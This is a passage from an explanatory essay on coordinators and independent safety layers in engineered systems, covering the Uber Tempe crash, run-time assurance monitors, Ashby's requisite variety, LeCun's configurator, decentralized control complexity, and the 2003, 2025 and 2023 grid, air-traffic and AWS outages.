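After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, and removed the delay. The original obstacles were real but solvable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then its cars drove no faster than 25 mph, compared with 45 before.

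### When every part works

Uber's computer reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The independence calculation counts failures, so it leaves out crashes like this one.

Nancy Leveson of MIT makes this objection to much of traditional safety engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents come from interactions between parts that each work as specified. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the sensors had probably produced a brief signal when the landing legs unfolded. The software registered this signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. It did what its written requirements specified, so a second computer built to those requirements would have done the same.

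Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Analysts using her method first define the limits the whole system must stay within. They then look for ways each controller's commands could break those limits, counting managers and regulators as controllers. A command may be missing or harmful, come at the wrong time, or last too long or end too soon. Analysts also compare each controller's model of its surroundings with reality. In the Tempe case, they would flag the one-second delay because it could make a braking command come too late, the computer's model because it left out jaywalkers, and Uber's reliance on operators it rarely checked.

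Defenders of protection layers can reply that an independent layer doesn't need to identify the cause of a failure. Emergency braking that responds to a person in front of the car works the same whether the main computer has crashed or has misclassified her. The simulations and the track test support this reply. But Volvo's braking was off because two systems that worked well separately could not work together. Layers built separately therefore still need to be analysed together, and this part of Leveson's objection seems right.

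### False trips and conflicting layers

Protection layers sometimes act when nothing is wrong. In a chemical plant, a false trip stops production. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by the F-16's protection system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The system's designers ranked their requirements with this risk in mind: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. The automatic manoeuvre is therefore unavailable during landing and aerial refuelling.

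To decide how long the system should wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a pull-up was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

Like the F-16 system, Uber's system delayed its response to avoid false alarms. The F-16 system bases its delay on the last moment at which a recovery still works, but Uber's delay lasted one second however little time remained.

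Process plants often use three sensors and act when two agree, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. If each sensor independently misses 1 demand in 100, at least two will miss the same demand only about 3 times in 10,000. But a technician who miscalibrates all three removes that benefit.

A filter can also intervene more gently by choosing the safe command closest to the primary controller's, instead of switching to a backup. It minimises (*u* − *u*_des)², where *u*_des is the primary controller's command and *u* is restricted to commands that keep the system recoverable. A car with such a filter would lose throttle gradually as it neared the wall. Finding the closest safe command usually takes more computing power than switching to a backup.

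Conflicts between layers are harder to remove. NASA's multi-monitor design leaves them to an arbiter. In the 2003 North American blackout, relays that protected individual lines helped the failure spread. A single system could instead handle both ground and air collisions, but Hobbs and colleagues report that building one greatly increases cost and development time. They also advise against run-time assurance where a simple, fully verified controller would do, because the extra parts can fail and give attackers more to exploit.

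### Dangers without a measurable boundary

A monitor needs a boundary that it can calculate from measurements. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an example in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Separate monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and can slow or stop the aircraft. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, for example by giving it only morning images, and then ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened before the aircraft broke its safety limits.

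The monitors could be simpler than the network because the danger could be measured as a distance, which conventional methods can estimate. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, lists a potential problem with this approach, which is that some monitors and backups may be as hard to verify as the component they guard. The Tempe crash was a harder case than the taxiway because Uber's computer measured where the woman was but also had to predict that she would keep walking in order to brake in time.

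When engineers can't measure the danger itself, they can measure something related to it. One of Cofer's monitors checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. This can catch unfamiliar conditions such as afternoon light, but it can miss a dangerous mistake the network makes on a familiar image.

Some dangers have no obvious measurement. Suppose an orchestrator has one language model summarise a patient's medical record and another recommend a drug from the summary. If the summary leaves out an allergy, a program that checks its length and format won't detect the omission. To catch it, a checker has to read the full record and judge what matters for the prescription, which is about as difficult as writing the summary. The system may also have no safe backup, since prescribing nothing could harm a patient who needs treatment that night.

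## The case that the hardest problem moves to the coordinator

A program that checks a medical summary for missing allergies has to do almost as much work as the model that wrote the summary. Similarly, to steer its subsystems well, a coordinator may have to work out nearly everything they were supposed to work out for it.

In IFAC's Warsaw volume in 1969, Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara wrote that if the coordinator has to solve the whole problem, there is no longer any reason to have levels. They called the search for a simpler problem that would still suffice "conceptually very difficult". Prices on the interactions provide such a problem for systems with bowl-shaped cost functions, but sceptics argue that other systems often have none.

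### Generators that no price can coordinate

Suppose a coordinator must meet a demand of exactly 10 MW with two identical generators. Each can stay idle at no cost or produce 10 MW at a cost of 50. The coordinator announces a price per megawatt, and each generator runs if the price is above 5, because it would then earn more than its cost.

At a price below 5, neither generator runs and supply is 10 MW short. Above 5, both run and there is a 10 MW surplus. At exactly 5, each generator breaks even whether it runs or not, so together they might produce 0, 10 or 20 MW. If the coordinator raises the price after every shortage and lowers it after every surplus, it will keep switching both generators on and off together. To match demand, the coordinator has to pick one generator and tell it to run.

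That choice is easy, because either generator will do. It becomes harder if the generators differ:

| Generator | Output when running | Cost of running | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 MW | 24 | 4 |
| B | 6 MW | 30 | 5 |
| C | 4 MW | 26 | 6.5 |

As the price rises, A starts first, then B, then C. Total output jumps from 0 to 6, 12 and 16 MW, so no price produces 10 MW. Two pairs meet the demand exactly: A and C at a cost of 50, and B and C at a cost of 56. The cheaper pair leaves out B, although B costs less per megawatt than C. Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition doesn't help either, because its cheapest mix of plans takes 4 MW from B, an amount B can't produce.

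To find A and C, the coordinator has to know what each generator produces and try combinations, which means solving the overall problem itself. Thirty on/off generators have about 1.07 billion combinations. Clever programs can skip most of them, but finding a combination that produces an exact total is an NP-complete problem, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

On/off choices cause less trouble in large power systems. If 100 generators of 10 MW each have slightly different costs, a rising price starts them one at a time, and the coordinator can always get within 10 MW of demand. One adjustable station can supply the rest. The trouble is greatest when a system has a few large units, or many identical ones that all switch on at the same price.

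### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), made a more general argument in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety relates the number of situations a controller faces to the number of responses it has. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online overview, states that a controller's own variety limits how much variety it can control.

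The logarithmic form of the law measures variety in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of commands

Suppose there are 16 possible disturbances (4 bits) and 4 possible commands (2 bits), and that under any one command, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then come from at most 4 disturbances, one for each command. The 16 disturbances must therefore produce at least 4 different outcomes, so at least 2 bits of variety remain.

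For example, demand might rise by any whole number of megawatts from 0 to 15, while the coordinator can order only 0, 4, 8 or 12 MW of extra power. If it always orders the largest amount that doesn't exceed the rise, a shortage of 0, 1, 2 or 3 MW remains.

A coordinator that sends each subsystem one setpoint has far fewer possible responses than a chemical plant has ways to go wrong. By the sceptics' reasoning, the coordinator must therefore become about as complicated as the plant.

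But local controllers can absorb most of the variety first. Suppose a local battery automatically covers any shortage of up to 3 MW. The coordinator's four commands are then enough to cover the rest, with the battery contributing 2 bits and the coordinator the other 2. The law applies to the control system as a whole, so the coordinator needs only enough variety to handle what the local controllers leave over. On a power grid, governors respond to thousands of small disturbances before automatic generation control (AGC) sends a command.

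This reply holds only while the local controllers have reserves. Once the battery is empty, the coordinator again has to handle 16 cases with 4 commands. Its workload is therefore greatest when a disturbance is large enough to exhaust every local reserve, because the local controllers can then do little to help.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. The proof above supports him, because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. That assumption fails in a well-insulated building, where an hour of cold wind and an hour of sunshine may leave the rooms at almost the same temperature without any command. A designer can therefore sometimes add insulation or a storage tank instead of a more complicated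 coordinator.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Sceptics can also cite a well-known theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). If the title's claim were true in the ordinary sense of "model", the coordinator of a whole plant would need a model of the whole plant.

In their setup, outcomes depend on both events in the system and actions by the regulator (the controller). They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the same outcome always occurs. They then prove that the simplest of the best regulators follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each event. They call this rule (a "mapping" in mathematics) a model.

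1. Suppose one of the best regulators sometimes responds to an event with one action and sometimes with another, and the two actions lead to different outcomes.
2. Let it choose the action with the more common outcome a little more often. The outcomes become less evenly spread, which lowers the entropy. (An even split between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 60–40 split has about 0.97.)
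3. But the regulator already had the lowest possible entropy, so this is a contradiction. All the actions it takes in response to a given event must lead to the same outcome.
4. Keep one of those actions and drop the others. The outcomes don't change, and each event now has a single action.

Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. "If the room is cold, turn on the heating" counts as a model, and so does "always leave the valve open" if no other rule does better. Low entropy doesn't mean a good outcome either, since a heating system that keeps a house at exactly 5°C all year reduces the entropy of the temperature to zero. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, but describe these as unnecessarily complex.

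In a blog post, the mathematician John Baez questioned whether the good regulator paper proves what it sets out to prove. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the actual result "pretty neat" despite the criticism. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks "with apparently no model in sight". They take this as a sign that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setup. In their own version, an observer can interpret a successful agent as having a model. An engineer could therefore build a working coordinator without deliberately giving it a model of the plant.

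The theorem doesn't require a coordinator to duplicate its subsystems. Automatic generation control (AGC), for example, follows a rule that maps events to actions, and it receives those events as a single number for a whole area.

The same paper also supports the sceptics by distinguishing regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to causes. A cow's brain raises its heat production when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin also detect cold air, so the cow can start to warm itself before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation by error can never be perfect, because an error has to occur before the regulator responds. AGC has this limitation, since it restores frequency only after frequency has moved away from its target. To prevent the drop, it would need advance warning of which power station was about to fail, and that takes far more information about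 the inside of each station. A coordinator that receives only a few summary numbers may have an easy task partly because it acts only after an error has occurred.

### LeCun's configurator

Some designs for AI include a coordinator whose task nobody has yet worked out. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a machine that would learn and plan more as animals do. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides it into six modules:

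- a perception module that estimates the state of the world;
- a world model that predicts what will happen next;
- a cost module that rates how undesirable a state is;
- an actor that proposes actions;
- a short-term memory;
- a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task.

Meta AI describes the configurator's role in the design as "executive control". For a robot pouring coffee, the configurator might focus the perception module on the pot and cup, set the world model to predict how liquids move, and set the cost module to penalise spills.

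LeCun discusses at length how the world model could learn, but leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals that the rest of the machine can achieve. In the terms of the 1969 theory, he has described the local problems but not the coordinator's problem. In a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called the paper as a whole a working document and compared it to giving the basic principles of rockets without the details of how to build them.

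*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* says that the configurator is "not specified in any detail" and seems to stand in for all the interactions between modules that LeCun would rather not think about. It also argues that the configurator is especially important for safety because people can change what the machine tries to do only through the configurator's adjustments to the cost module. LeCun suggests keeping these adjustments simple, perhaps by letting the configurator set only the relative weights of a few built-in drives, and he wants some cost terms to act as safety guardrails. The essay objects that he doesn't specify those terms or explain how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

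In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) places the main difficulty in the "intrinsic cost", the part of the cost module that contains the built-in drives, rather than in the configurator. If he is right, a perfect configurator would still direct the machine towards the wrong things. This weakens the claim that the hardest problem always moves to the coordinator, since here it may lie in a module that the coordinator directs.

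LeCun later returned to the idea of a central controller, but he didn't complete the configurator. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a machine with one system for learning by observation, another for learning by action, and a "System M" that would connect them to each other, to the senses and to a memory. An animal's equivalent of System M, for instance, shuts off the senses and muscles during sleep while the brain replays memories and learns from them.

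System M would receive only a few signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty or energy level, and open or close connections in response. It would not process images or motor commands. The three also propose fixing its rules from the start, much as evolution fixes some of an animal's instincts. Both choices would make the coordinator simpler to run.

Someone still has to find the right rules for System M, and Dupoux and colleagues suggest doing this with a computer version of evolution. It would simulate an agent's whole lifetime of learning, score the result, adjust the design and start again. Each lifetime would give only one data point, and they expect the search to need millions. If a simulated lifetime took one hour, a single computer would need about 114 years to run a million of them. Under this plan, the hard part moves from operating System M to designing it.

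They call System M only a blueprint and write that AI still lacks a unified control system of this kind. They say researchers and engineers do this job for now by choosing the data and training methods. The paper mentions the 2022 configurator as an earlier proposal but does not present System M as a finished version of it.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a small part of this idea in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. Their system uses a written description of a task to determine what it keeps from an image. They tested it in three simulated environments, including one in which a pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target while similar blocks move around it. Its planning success was on average 22.3% better than its strongest rival's. With eight distracting objects, it kept 83.8% of the success rate it had without any, while the rival systems kept 42.0%.

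That is good evidence that configuring perception for a task helps. But people wrote the task descriptions, so the experiments don't show how a configurator would choose a subgoal or adjust the cost module.

### Brooks's robots without a master

If the coordinator is so hard to build, engineers could try to do without one. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took this approach in the 1980s. Most mobile robots of the time used sensor readings to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. Brooks thought this central stage of modeling and planning was slow and fragile.

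*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) described a robot made of layers, each with its own path from sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override some signals in the layers below it, but the lower layers kept running. If the exploring layer failed, the robot would still avoid obstacles. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

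The robots that Brooks's group built did surprisingly well. One called Herbert roamed the laboratory's offices and collected empty soda cans. When its wheels had brought it to a can, the arm's controller detected that they had stopped turning and began to reach, without a command from a central program. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground using 57 small, simple programs and no central controller. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners covered the floor by using simple behaviours, such as following walls, instead of a map.

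Robots like these make people doubt the broad reading of the good regulator theorem. They also show that a system can behave usefully without a coordinator that understands the whole task.

Brooks's layered robots still needed coordination. He and his colleagues decided in advance which layers could override which, and built that fixed ranking into the connections. This works when the robot can sense a cue for its next step, such as the stopped wheels that cued Herbert's arm. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh argued that the approach would not extend to tasks that require a machine to reason about things it can't currently sense. For example, a robot can't decide which spare parts to order for next month just by sensing its surroundings today.

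### The price of separate information

Brooks wanted robots that worked, and he did not try to prove that their behaviour was optimal. Optimal behaviour is much harder to calculate for several controllers with separate information than for one controller.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents such as two robots pushing a box together. The agents share the goal of collecting the highest expected reward over a fixed number of steps. Each chooses its actions based on its own sensor readings, and they can't freely exchange what they know. A planner works out every agent's instructions in advance.

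| Who acts | Complexity class | What this means for large problems |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that always knows the full state | P-complete | Fast methods exist |
| One controller with partial observation | PSPACE-complete | Probably no fast method, but exponential time is enough |
| Two or more controllers with separate information | NEXP-complete | Certainly no fast method, and probably doubly exponential time |

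In doubly exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. Suppose each of two robots gets one of two readings at every step and then chooses between two actions. Over three steps, a robot can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories of readings, and its plan must assign an action to each. That gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 plans for each robot and about 268 million pairs of plans.

A single controller that received both robots' readings would have more histories to consider, because it could distinguish more cases. But it could deal with them one at a time, working backwards from the last step.

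| Steps | Histories that one controller can handle one at a time | Pairs of plans for two separate robots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,092 | 268 million |
| 4 | 17,476 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 279,620 | 2.1 × 10³⁷ |

(The histories of the single controller include its earlier actions as well as the readings.)

The separate robots can't split the problem this way, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, and the other may have received any of several readings. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a single controller can usually condense its whole history into one estimate of the current state, but separate controllers generally have no such summary. A good algorithm can often avoid checking every pair of plans, but the theorem limits how well any algorithm can do in the worst case.

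Bernstein and colleagues prove the result with a tiling puzzle, in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment gives each robot a different position on a large floor, and the robot must name the tile that belongs there. The robots can't confer, so their answers are certain to fit only if they agreed on a valid design for the whole floor beforehand. The floor can be enormous even though each position takes few bits to describe, since twenty bits are enough to identify any square on a floor of more than a million squares.

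With three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined readings reveal the full state. No single agent has all of that information.

This favours a coordinator, because collecting every reading at every step in one place turns the problem back into a single-controller problem. That helps only if messages are fast and use few resources, and the box-pushing robots may lose time whenever they stop to communicate. A coordinator with partial observation still faces a PSPACE-complete problem.

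The theorem covers the worst case of finding an exactly optimal plan over a fixed number of steps. Designers often accept a plan that is good but not optimal, and many systems have weaker interactions than the tiling puzzle. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes NP-complete if the agents' readings together reveal the full state and no agent affects another's state or readings. That is still hard, but much less so. These agents interact only through their shared reward, which makes them an extreme case of what Simon called near-decomposability.

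Here too, a central planner has to write the robots' instructions before they start. Running the robots without a coordinator therefore moves the coordination work to the design stage, where it becomes harder if the result must be optimal.

### Difficulty and the cost of errors

Sceptics often claim both that the coordinator's task is as hard as the whole problem and that its errors do the most damage, but either claim can be true without the other.

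The coordinator's task is harder in some systems than in others. A coordinator of three on/off generators has to solve the whole problem, but one that sets prices on smooth interactions only has to subtract and multiply. Engineers can usually check how hard the task will be before they build anything, by comparing the information the coordinator needs with what a single controller of the whole system would need.

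Even a very simple coordinator can make the most damaging errors. Suppose a coordinator forecasts demand and divides it equally among 20 generators, which takes one division. If one generator produces 5% too little, the total is only 0.25% too low. If all 20 have independent errors of about 5%, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 1.1%. But if the coordinator's forecast is 5% too low, every generator's setpoint is 5% too low, and so is the total.

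Conversely, failing to find the best solution to a hard problem can add little to the cost. If generators A, B and C were allowed to produce a little more than 10 MW, the coordinator could run A and B at a cost of 54 instead of A and C at 50. With hundreds of generators, finding the best combination might take a lot of computing, but a reasonable guess might cost only a few per cent more.

The damage a coordinator's error can do also depends on which commands the subsystems can reject. A turbine with its own overspeed protection shuts down at a dangerous speed, whatever setpoint it receives. LeCun's configurator would adjust the costs that the other modules use to evaluate plans, so a wrong adjustment could make all of them rate a harmful plan as good. The guardrail terms might prevent this if the configurator could not weaken them, but LeCun's design leaves open whether it could.

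## What failures in power grids, air traffic and cloud computing show

How much damage a coordinator does in practice depends on whether it can detect what is going wrong in the subsystems and whether they keep working when it fails. Investigators can establish both after a failure, and the public accounts of four large failures since 2003 are detailed enough to check them.

### North America, 14 August 2003

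The blackout began in Ohio a few minutes after 4 p.m. It hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), and parts of the United States had no power for two days.

Two control rooms could have noticed the problem developing. FirstEnergy, the utility around Cleveland and Akron, operated the lines that failed first. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored the wider area as FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that calculates the flow on every line from measurements and a model of the network. Operators use the result to work out what would happen if another line failed.

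- **12:15:** MISO's estimator stopped giving usable results because its model still included a line in Indiana that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on.
- **14:14:** The alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The screens stayed on, and no message warned the operators that the alarms had stopped.
- **14:41:** The server that ran the alarm program failed. Its backup took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.
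- **15:05 to 15:41:** Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, one after another. The first carried less than half its rated load. No alarm sounded for any of them.
- **16:04:** MISO's estimator was running automatically again, after a second missing line had delayed the repair.
- **16:06:** Relays disconnected a fourth line, and within about seven minutes the blackout had spread as far as New York and Ontario.

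For well over an hour, FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. Staff at neighbouring companies phoned to report odd readings, but nothing in the control room confirmed them. The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) groups the causes under four headings. Three concern what people in control rooms knew: poor understanding of the system, poor situational awareness, and poor diagnostic support from the reliability coordinators. The fourth is poor tree trimming.

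The fourth line had not touched a tree. Its relay detected short circuits by dividing voltage by current, since a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. But an overloaded line on a weakened grid also has low voltage and high current. Suppose a line normally runs at 200 kilovolts and 1 kiloamp, a ratio of 200 ohms, and its relay trips below 60 ohms. At 170 kilovolts and 3.4 kiloamps the ratio is 50 ohms, so the relay disconnects the line even though it has no fault.

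Each relay protected its own line by disconnecting it, which shifted the flow onto the remaining lines. If three lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 80 MW each, the loss of one leaves 120 MW on each of the other two. The relays operated independently of the control room, as protection engineers recommend, and they kept working when operators there could not see the state of the grid. Their settings did not account for how a disconnection would affect the rest of the grid.

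### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage. It cut power to more than 50 million people, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. A 49-member expert panel attributed it to many interacting factors in its final report, published in March by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026).

Voltage on a grid depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors can absorb it. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

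That morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, was also dealing with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. The times in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which is the panel's press presentation, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two bouts of oscillation. Operators damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
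| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and takes 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW begins to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
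| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, fails |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped the next plant. The third group of disconnections came 78 seconds after the voltage first rose.

Spain's rules required very little of most plants in such a situation. Renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units at 100 MW, for example, absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Renewables supplied 82% of the power at the time, according to NESO, the British system operator.

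Conventional plants had to keep their reactive power near a reference value at least 75% of the time, but several large ones did not. The rule did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and plants that missed the target faced no penalty. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and the amount generators supplied.

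Red Eléctrica's own shunt reactors could have helped lower the voltage, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage down. Reconnecting them required a manual decision and took more time than the operators had. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could monitor most rooftop solar panels, and many of the panels switched off as the voltage rose.

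The parties disagree about which of these failures matters most. Red Eléctrica published its own account in June 2025. According to a summary by the German think tank Agora Energiewende, the company reported that several conventional plants did not provide the expected voltage control, and that some equipment disconnected while the voltage was still within the range it had to tolerate.

Two large generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for a technical review that points the other way. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, notes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for that day than for any other in 2025. One generator had dropped out the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Operators had also made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which EPRI thinks can make it harder for them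 to track the grid's condition. EPRI says it does not judge who was to blame, and it worked from the panel's factual report of October 2025 rather than the final one.

The panel's findings support part of each account. Some plants missed the 75% target, and some tripped too early. But Spain also allowed the voltage on its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, and some plants were allowed to disconnect above 435. Even if those plants and the operator followed their rules, there would be no margin between the two limits. This seems the most important finding for the dispute, because better compliance would not have restored that margin.

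The blackout also led to political argument over Spain's reliance on renewables (Euronews, 2026). Some commentators blamed a shortage of heavy spinning machines, whose inertia slows changes in frequency. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised.

Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls, worked as designed in both countries. It could not stop the collapse because engineers had designed it for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage. The lines to France tripped, which kept the failure from spreading and left the rest of Europe almost undisturbed.

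### UK air traffic, 28 August 2023

The British failure began with one valid flight plan. A system at NERL, the company that controls most UK airspace, receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It extracts the part of each route that lies in UK airspace and sends it to controllers' screens. All the controllers rely on the system to know what traffic is coming, but it gives them no orders, so it is a coordinator only in a loose sense.

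The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the system.

1. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the exit point.
2. It correctly rejected the first two candidates, because Eurocontrol's software had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
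3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The software accepted it, and now had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it.
5. It treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down, so that no false information would reach the controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan, and shut down too.

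All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NERL and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and broken connections. A software error like this one would stop the backup as well as the primary system.

The shutdown happened at 08:32 on a public holiday. Controllers could keep working because their workstations used stored flight data covering the next four hours. Staff typed in changes by hand, processing about 60 flight plans an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800.

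An engineer on site tried a restart at 08:59. But the message system that feeds the flight planner had never received confirmation that the faulty plan was processed, so it kept the plan at the front of its queue. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the message system sent the plan again and the planner shut down again. Both systems behaved as designed. NERL's engineers understood each system well, but none knew the connection between the two well enough to find the cause.

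A more specialised engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NERL limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60, and to 30 from 13:00. The stored data ran out at 12:32. The engineers contacted the supplier at 12:39, and within about half an hour the supplier worked out that the engineers had to remove one flight plan from the queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

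The restart came 108 minutes after NERL called the supplier. If NERL had called straight after the failed restart at 08:59, the same interval would have put the successful restart at 10:47, before the first restrictions. This estimate is rough, because the supplier benefited from tests that NERL's engineers had already done, but it suggests that the four-hour store was long enough and that the problem was the order of phone calls.

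NERL and the review panel disagree about whether the software should have shut down. NERL argues that the software could not determine whether one flight plan was bad or hundreds, so stopping and raising an alarm was the safest choice. The panel still thinks the system should have set the plan aside and carried on. An addendum to the review strengthens the panel's case. The original 2018 software contained a check that would have sent this plan to a person and continued with the others. The check disappeared when the supplier rewrote the software in 2021, and NERL had never known about it.

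The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, and the panel puts the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The controllers worked safely without the central system, but they had to handle far fewer aircraft to do so.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from large groups of data centres. Its northern Virginia region failed late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, when a database service called DynamoDB became unreachable. Many other Amazon services store their own records in DynamoDB.

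Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, a program called the Planner writes plans that specify which machines should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans to DNS. They run independently in three separate zones so that the loss of one zone cannot stop the updates.

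1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one. The check it had made at the start was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran its clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

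Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any of the three Enactors from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records. The spare Enactors caused the failure, because a single Enactor, even a slow one, could not have overwritten another's work.

The addresses vanished at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted nearly 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m.

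Much of that time went to restoring the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. This system holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it has to renew every few minutes by recording a check in DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases ran out across the region. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once, and requests expired before it could complete them.

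Suppose a manager handles 100 lease renewal requests a minute and each request expires after 5 minutes. If 400 requests are in the queue, all succeed, but if there are 1,500, only the first 500 succeed. The other 1,000 expire, and each adds a new attempt to the end of the queue. If the manager still spends time on every expired request, it needs 10 minutes to process them, and by then the new attempts have expired too, so it stays fully busy but renews no more leases. If engineers empty the queue and admit 400 requests at a time, the manager can renew all 1,500 leases in 15 minutes.

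AWS's engineers did much the same. They had no established procedure for this situation, but at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting the managers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease. The system that tells new servers how to connect to the network then had a backlog, which took until 10:36 a.m. to clear.

That backlog also caused another coordinator to act on false readings. AWS runs automatic health checks on its load balancers, the machines that distribute traffic, and removes any that fail. The checks started using new servers before those servers had working network connections, so they reported failures in healthy equipment. Load balancers dropped out of service and came back, and eventually the automation removed capacity in whole zones. It did more harm than having no coordinator at all, until engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m. and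 the healthy equipment returned to service.

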